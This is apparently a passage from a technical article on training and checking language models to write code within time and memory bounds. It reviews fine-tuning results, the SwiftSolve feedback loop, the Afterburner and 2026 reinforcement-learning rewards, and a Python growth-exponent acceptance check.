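When Chambon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, continuing its training on human solutions, some versions learned to label the solutions and others learned to write them when given the problem and the bound. The training covered 2,000 problems, with ten solutions for each complexity class, and went through the set ten times. These are the results in percent, with Pass@1 for program synthesis and All@1 for the rest:

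| | Program synthesis | Labelling time | Writing to a time bound | Writing to a memory bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 29.6 | 33.8 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Trained to label time | 27.4 | 36.5 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Trained to label memory | 26.6 | 9.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Trained to write to time bounds | 23.2 | 34.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Trained to write to memory bounds | 23.4 | 34.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Training on time labels improved the labelling score only slightly and left the writing score about the same. The experiment is too weak to rule out that better labelling leads to better code. The labelling score rose by 8% in relative terms. A proportional rise in the writing score would have taken it from 3.1 to about 3.35, a gain of less than one problem out of 311, which is too small for a test of this size to detect.

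Training on memory labels made the model much worse at labelling running time, but its score for writing code to a time bound fell only from 3.1 to 2.4. This seems to be better evidence that writing to a bound doesn't depend on labelling, though the model may have kept its knowledge of running time if the training mainly taught it which answers are common for memory. A useful experiment would need to greatly improve labelling accuracy on new kinds of programs before testing the model's code.

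Training on the writing task itself made the results worse. The share of problems the model could solve at all fell from 29.6% to 23.2%, and All@1 needs two working programs for nearly every problem. That loss alone would lower the writing score to roughly

3.1 × (23.2 / 29.6)² ≈ 1.9.

The measured score was 1.2, about two problems lower, so there is no sign that the training raised the share of working programs in the right class.

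One possible reason is that fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the text of a human solution. `pop(0)` and `popleft()` differ by a few characters, and the training never runs the program to find out which is slow. Chambon and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning, where the model's own programs earn a score, or prompting over several turns. Both methods can include measurements of running time.

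### Measuring and rewriting

A feedback loop works like this:

1. The model writes a program.
2. A script checks the answers, runs the program on larger and larger inputs, and estimates how its running time grows.
3. If the growth exceeds the bound, the script sends the model the bound, the input sizes and the measured times.
4. The model rewrites the program, and the script measures again until the program passes or the attempts run out.

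For `unique`, the message might include the O(n) bound and the measured times of 0.32 seconds for a list of 8,000 distinct items and 1.28 seconds for 16,000. This is more informative than a timeout report, which helped little in *PROBE*, because it shows that the time grows quadratically. A profiler could also show that the membership test takes nearly all the time.

*SwiftSolve* automates such a loop for C++ programs. Claude Opus 4 plans an algorithm, and a rule-based filter rejects plans that look slow. GPT-4.1 writes the code, and a profiler runs it on input sizes from 0 to 100,000 with a two-second limit. An analysis step then estimates the complexity class and, if the program is too slow, proposes a repair, such as replacing a nested loop with a hash lookup. The system allows three attempts per problem.

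It solved 16 of 26 problems (61.5%) at the first attempt, 20 within two attempts and 21 (80.8%) within three. Some of this gain could come simply from trying again. A fair control would give the same models three attempts without any measurements, but the comparison is with single attempts by GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.

The loop also does not enforce a requested bound. It calls a program efficient if its estimated class is O(n log n) or better, whatever the problem. An O(n log n) program would therefore pass a request for O(n), while multiplying two n × n matrices, one of the tasks, could never pass honestly, because just writing out the result takes n² steps. (The 16 tasks attributed to BigO(Bench) have names such as "binary_search" and "merge_sort", and seem closer to textbook exercises than to that benchmark's contest problems.)

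Another weakness is that its default test input contains only the number n and no data. For example, a C++ version of `duplicate_by_pairs` might read n, create an array of n zeros, and then try to read n integers into it. With no integers to read, the array stays full of zeros, so the first two items match and the program stops after one comparison. Preparing the array still takes linear time, so the profiler would measure linear growth and the loop would accept a quadratic program. Developers can supply a better input generator for each task.

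The filter for plans is also crude. It rejects any plan that contains the word "recursion" if n is at least 10,000, although a recursive merge sort takes only O(n log n). *SwiftSolve* attributes all 21 failures in its 78 runs to excessive time or memory, but the filter ended some of those runs before any code existed. The system's success rate is therefore weak evidence about complexity classes. *SwiftSolve* also states that it will report how often the estimated class matches BigO(Bench)'s label, but gives no figure.

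### Rewarding faster rewrites

A model can also learn from measurements during training. *Afterburner* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, to improve programs over repeated rewrites. At each step the model receives the problem, its previous program and that program's measured time and memory use. It writes a new version, and the system keeps whichever performs better.

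The training method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes 16 answers to the same prompt, each answer earns a reward, and the training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is

R = 0.2·F + 0.5·C + 0.3·E,

where F depends on whether the answer has the right format and C on whether the program passes its tests. If the goal is speed and the program passes, the efficiency part is

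E = tanh((T_old − T_new) / T_old),

where T_old and T_new are the running times before and after the rewrite. The function tanh flattens out as its input grows, so very large improvements earn little extra.

This reward barely distinguishes a better complexity class from a better constant factor. Suppose a quadratic program takes two seconds on the tests. A rewrite that halves the time but stays quadratic has E = tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.46 and adds 0.14 to the reward. A linear-time rewrite that takes 0.02 seconds has E = tanh(0.99) ≈ 0.76 and adds 0.23. The linear-time rewrite could be thousands of times faster than the quadratic one on larger inputs, but its reward is only 0.09 higher.

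The trained model wrote faster code. Before training, the model solved 28.0% of 300 LeetCode problems and averaged 12.4 on a time score where 100 means matching or beating every human solution. After training and ten rewrites, it solved 61.7% and averaged 45.2. If failed programs score zero, the average working program rose from about the 44th percentile of human solutions to about the 73rd.

After four rewrites, the trained model had a time score of 40.8 with feedback from performance measurements and 34.2 without it. Removing the feedback lowered the score by just 1.2 points for a version that had learned only by imitating pairs of slow and fast programs. A model may therefore have to learn how to use measurements before it benefits much from a loop like *SwiftSolve*'s.

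However, the share of attempts that produced a working program slower than every human solution rose from 0.33% to 7.33%. Among working programs alone, the share rose from about 1% to 12%, so the increase isn't explained by the trained model solving many more problems. Programs slower than every human solution may well have a worse complexity class, but percentile ranks cannot confirm this. Du and colleagues deliberately measured time and memory instead of growth, on the grounds that big-O misses much of what makes real programs fast.

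### Rewarding correct programs only if they are fast

Later work found a reward that produced faster programs with little loss of correctness. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a fast program in a single attempt, with no earlier version to improve. Their initial contest tests took an average of 0.088 seconds, so timing noise could hide the difference between a good algorithm and a bad one. Rewarding short running times on those tests hardly changed the results. The team therefore generated 352,740 tests with larger inputs, ran programs on separate machines to reduce interference, and selected about 1,300 problems on which human solutions differed clearly in speed.

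The most effective reward was all or nothing. A program earned 1 if it passed the correctness tests and its average rank across the large tests was in the fastest 30% of human solutions, and −1 otherwise. The table compares this with rewarding correctness alone. All figures are percentages, and the last column is arithmetic from the other two:

| | Correct | Correct and in fastest half of human solutions | Share of correct programs in fastest half |
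|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, correctness only | 43.5 | 18.0 | 41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, correctness on more and larger tests | 46.9 | 20.6 | 44 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, speed rank required | 46.2 | 31.3 | 68 |
| CWM 32B, correctness only | 69.8 | 30.7 | 44 |
| CWM 32B, correctness on more and larger tests | 71.5 | 35.6 | 50 |
| CWM 32B, speed rank required | 70.2 | 50.4 | 72 |

For both models, the reward raised the share of correct programs that met a speed standard, without a significant loss of correctness. The larger tests account for a small part of the gain. For CWM 32B, the reward added 14.8 points over training on the same tests without it, well above the team's most cautious margin of error of 4.7 points.

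A tight time limit on the large tests worked nearly as well as ranking. With a half-second limit, 29.4% of Qwen 2.5 7B's programs were both correct and in the fastest half, compared with 22.1% with a two-second limit. The limit acts as an implied bound, and it has to be strict enough to fail slow algorithms.

Giving separate credit for correctness and speed was less successful. It produced about the same share of fast programs among the correct ones, 71%, but only 35.8% of Qwen 2.5 7B's programs were correct, so there were fewer fast, correct programs overall. This reward gave partial credit to programs that were fast and wrong. When the reward covered speed alone, the model stopped producing correct programs altogether. (*Afterburner* also adds its rewards together, but gives nothing for efficiency if a program fails.)

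These gains are in speed, and ranking a program against human solutions does not show its complexity class. The large inputs should favour better classes, but faster input reading or a faster inner loop can also improve a program's rank. The abstract reports that the trained model improved the complexity class in 13% of cases, compared with 22% for the fastest correct human submissions. On Meta's publication page, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues give 14% and 28%. By either set of figures, training produced some changes of class, at roughly half the human rate. Far more than 14% of the programs became faster, so much of the speed-up must have come from constant factors.

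The gains were also smaller on hard problems, where finding the fast algorithm is probably the main obstacle. The share of CWM 32B's correct programs in the fastest half rose from 43% to 67% on easy problems and from 44% to 60% on hard ones.

The 2026 experiments didn't include requests for a particular complexity class, so they don't show whether a model trained this way would meet a request for O(n log n). Rewarding a model for doing so would require measuring how running time grows with input size during training, and Chambon and colleagues think curve fitting may take too much computation for that. Checking an upper bound might take less, since timing a program at two large input sizes gives a rough exponent. Measuring growth properly takes little computation for a single function that somebody intends to use.

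### An acceptance check for one function

For example, checking a function that removes repeated items from a list while keeping the rest in order begins with a precise requirement. For a list of n integers, all of which may be different, the function must run in O(n) time, counting each set operation as one step. The requirement states how many items may be different because the running time of `unique` depends on that number.

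Next come the inputs. A list without repeats is the worst case for `unique`. The following code generates such lists, doubles their length until a run takes two seconds or the list passes a million items, and calculates the growth exponent over the last three doublings:

```python
from math import log2
from time import perf_counter

def all_different(n):
    return list(range(n))

def best_time(func, make_input, n):
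    times = []
    for _ in range(3):
        data = make_input(n)
        begin = perf_counter()
        func(data)
        times.append(perf_counter() - begin)
    return min(times)

def growth_exponent(func, make_input):
    n = 1_000
    times = [best_time(func, make_input, n)]
    while times[-1] < 2 and n < 1_000_000:
        n *= 2
        times.append(best_time(func, make_input, n))
    return log2(times[-1] / times[-4]) / 3
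```

Interruptions from other programs can only make a run slower, so taking the fastest of three runs removes most of their effect. Each run gets a fresh list in case the function changes its input. The calculation needs at least four sizes, so a program that is already slow at 1,000 items needs a smaller starting size.

Suppose that comparing two list items takes 10 nanoseconds and that `unique_fast` needs 100 nanoseconds per item. The check would then give these results:

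| Function | Input | Last four sizes | Last four times (ms) | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `unique` | all different | 4,000 to 32,000 | 80, 320, 1,280, 5,120 | 2.0 |
| `unique_fast` | all different | 128,000 to 1,024,000 | 12.8, 25.6, 51.2, 102.4 | 1.0 |
| `unique` | answers from 1 to 5 | 128,000 to 1,024,000 | 3.8, 7.7, 15.4, 30.7 | 1.0 |

A reasonable rule for this bound is to reject any function whose exponent exceeds 1.3. This rule rejects `unique` and would also reject a program that takes n√n steps, whose exponent is 1.5. It leaves some room for timing noise and for the slowdown when data outgrow the processor's cache. However, `unique` passes when tested on the answers from 1 to 5, so the check can miss a slow function if the input is badly chosen.

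The rule cannot separate O(n) from O(n log n), because the exponent for O(n log n) is only about 1.08 over the largest sizes here. Few users would mind, but if the difference matters, counting comparisons is more reliable than timing the program. When a prompt asks for an exact class such as Θ(n²), the rule also needs a minimum exponent, so that a linear program fails.

Correctness needs its own test, because a function that returns an empty list immediately would satisfy any time bound. The slow function, `unique`, gives the right answer on every list of integers, so it can serve as the reference solution for thousands of short random lists, including empty ones and ones with many repeats.

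Functions with two size variables need several families of inputs. For `distances`, the breadth-first search with a bound of O(n + m), one family should have a starting node that links directly to every other node, to expose the time `pop(0)` takes. Another should keep n fixed while m grows.

The check should run on the same interpreter as the finished program. For example, a string-building loop that is linear on CPython could be quadratic on an interpreter that copies the string at every step.
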